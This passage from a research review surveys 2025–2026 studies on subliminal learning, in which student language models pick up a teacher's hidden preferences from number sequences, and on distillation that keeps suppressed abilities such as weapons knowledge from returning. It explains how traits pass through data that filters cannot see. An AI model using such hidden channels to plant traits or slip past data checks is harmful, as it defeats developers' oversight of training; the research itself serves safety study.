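The theorem explains why transfer is possible but not what changes inside a language model. One proposal is that the student learns a steering vector. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts a model's internal signals in a nearly constant direction, and that training a student on numbers the prompted model writes shifts the student's signals in a similar direction. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher's signals while it wrote the numbers, its students hardly learned the trait. When they reset the student's signals along the direction it had learned, more than half of the trait disappeared.

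This account predicts which traits will transfer. For four of the 16 animals, the direction did not make the untrained model prefer the animal, and students did not learn those four preferences from numbers either. The account also suggests that transfer between models is weak because the same preference has different side effects on the numbers that different models write.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found such a vector only in students whose teachers had been steered with one. Those students reproduced the teacher's vector at the same layer. Students of prompted teachers did not, although they acquired the preference at least as well. Part of the disagreement may come from the measurement. Hadley and Gultepe compared both kinds of student with a vector taken from requests such as "Tell me about cats", while Blank and colleagues took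 theirs from the teacher's actual system prompt. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a steering vector directly on a prompted teacher's numbers, which is harder to explain this way.

Their other experiment tested whether the link between animals and numbers has any meaning. For example, a cat-loving model might write more nines because cats have nine lives. If the link is meaningful, adding random noise to the weights should weaken the transfer by blurring what the model has learned. When they added the same noise to teacher and student, the transfer instead became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model. This suggests that the link is mostly an accident of the particular weights.

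In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute hidden trait transfer to LoRA, a method that trains small matrices added to the model instead of all its weights. The size of these matrices, called the rank, is adjustable. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves named wolves in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. The effect disappeared when all the weights were trained. At rank 32, the figure fell to 12.9% when the researchers left out the system prompt that had accompanied the numbers in training.

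Later work contradicts the strong form of this claim. Feng (2026), in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, obtained the effect at every rank and with all weights trained, given a suitable learning rate and enough data. Blank and colleagues had also reported that the effect needs an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, but *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports transfer in a small Pythia model with plain gradient descent and all weights trained, though this required a much higher learning rate. So neither LoRA nor Adam is necessary, but the strength of the effect depends heavily on training settings, which may explain why attempts to reproduce it have given different results.

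Li and colleagues extend their account of the digit network to language models, arguing that varied, meaningless text should reveal more of the teacher than text on one subject. Their Qwen students chose cats in 90.8% of answers when trained on the teacher's numbers, 63.1% when trained on its answers to random gibberish, and 34.3% when trained on its answers to medical questions. The order fits the prediction, but the three datasets differ in more than variety, so the test does not rule out other explanations.

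A student may also acquire only the topic of its teacher's preference. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2026) included teachers that had been told to hate cats. Their students named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, nearly as often as the students of cat-loving teachers (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). These students had mostly picked up the topic of cats. The teacher's attitude did matter for the color crimson, which students named as a favorite in 65% of answers when the teacher loved it and 3% when the teacher hated it. Most experiments use only teachers that love something, so they cannot show whether students acquired a preference or only a topic.

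### Suppressed abilities and a fresh student

If hidden traits pass mainly between models with matching weights, much of what a teacher hides should not pass to a student with new random weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) tested this for abilities that developers try to remove from a model, such as knowledge useful for weapons. The removal methods, known as unlearning, usually only suppress these abilities, and a few steps of further training bring them back.

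Researchers pretrained a model with 100 million parameters on equal amounts of English and Korean, then tried to remove the Korean. Their ideal target was a second model trained only on English. They trained two students to match the target's outputs almost perfectly, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Then they trained both students on Korean. The student that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the target model, while the one that started from the bilingual model's weights relearned it much faster. Two models with almost identical outputs can differ greatly in how quickly they learn the same skill.

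An ideal model does not exist in practice, so Lee and colleagues next used the bilingual model as the teacher, after ordinary unlearning had suppressed its Korean. A randomly initialized student trained on its probabilities learned English but relearned Korean much more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases about as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean. The same held for a model that had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The result was weaker where the original unlearning had worked poorly, because the teacher's outputs still showed some of the unwanted ability.

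Training a student from scratch is expensive, so they also tried damaging the teacher's weights only partly before distillation:

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale, and $\alpha$ runs from 0, which leaves the weights alone, to 1, which replaces them entirely. More damage made the ability harder to recover and increased the computation needed for the repair. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing power. On a larger pretrained model, it made hazardous knowledge harder to recover but also lowered the average MMLU score by 4.88%, which Lee and colleagues attribute to too little distillation.

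The experiment resembles subliminal learning in reverse, with two differences. The student that relearned Korean quickly already had Korean in its starting weights, so it did not get it from its teacher. Unlearning had also trained the teacher not to show its Korean, while a cat-loving teacher shows its preference whenever someone asks about animals. Fresh students relearned Korean slowly, which is good evidence that the suppressed ability did not transfer in any useful amount. A slight preference could still have transferred unnoticed, because the tests measured only how fast an ability came back.

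### An old effect or a new one

The table compares forms of transfer in which the student learns something that its training inputs do not display.

| | Targets | Inputs | Shared initialization | What passes | Visible in the data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted class | Probabilities for all classes | Images of other classes | Not needed | Recognition of the missing class | Yes, as small probabilities |
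| Noise inputs | Probabilities for all classes | Random pixels | Not needed | Part of the task, less on harder tasks | Yes, as probabilities |
| Watermark | Sampled tokens or probabilities | Ordinary text | Not needed | A bias toward secretly chosen tokens | Only with the key |
| Auxiliary logits | Outputs that stand for no class | Random pixels | Output layers must match; matching hidden layers help | Recognition of all classes | Not without the shared output layers |
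| Number sequences | Sampled tokens | Requests for numbers | Not strictly needed, but transfer is usually much weaker without it | A preference, or only its topic | Not by reading |

When the number-sequence result appeared in 2025, the software developer Simon Willison described it on his blog as the transmission of "dark knowledge". The description fits in a broad sense, because in both cases a student imitates a teacher's outputs on some inputs and its behavior changes on others. Earlier students had inherited their teachers' insensitivity to color from photographs in natural colors, and traces of a private photograph of a red parrot from pictures of other red things. The dependence on initial weights also has a precedent, since Wang and colleagues' distilled digits worked best on the exact network they had optimized them for.

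The auxiliary experiment does not fit the narrow sense of the term, because its targets contain no probabilities for digits. This difference matters when filtering training data. Someone who inspects the soft targets in the omitted-digit experiment can find and delete the values for class 3, but a filter for animal names would remove nothing from the number sequences because they contain no such names.

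Training a student on the teacher's full probabilities can pass on more than training it on sampled text, as happened with Dubiński and colleagues' random function. But some of the extra transfer could be ordinary dark knowledge, because the targets from a teacher that loves bears include a probability for "bear".

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* includes a test that separates transfer through the probabilities of animal names from any other route. Between copies of the same Pythia model, part of a preference for bears still passed after animal names were removed from the loss. When a Pythia model with 160 million parameters taught one with 410 million, almost none of the preference passed without those names. Nearly all of the transfer between different models had therefore gone through the probabilities of animal names, which is dark knowledge in the narrow sense. Only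 the student that shared its teacher's weights learned something more, as the theorem would lead one to expect. That remainder could still have come from bear-related words that were not on the list of removed names, although the larger student would have seen those words too.

The transfer between different models also weakens Google DeepMind's case against subliminal learning as the cause of Gemini's inherited traits. Different starting weights make subliminal learning a less likely cause but do not rule it out.
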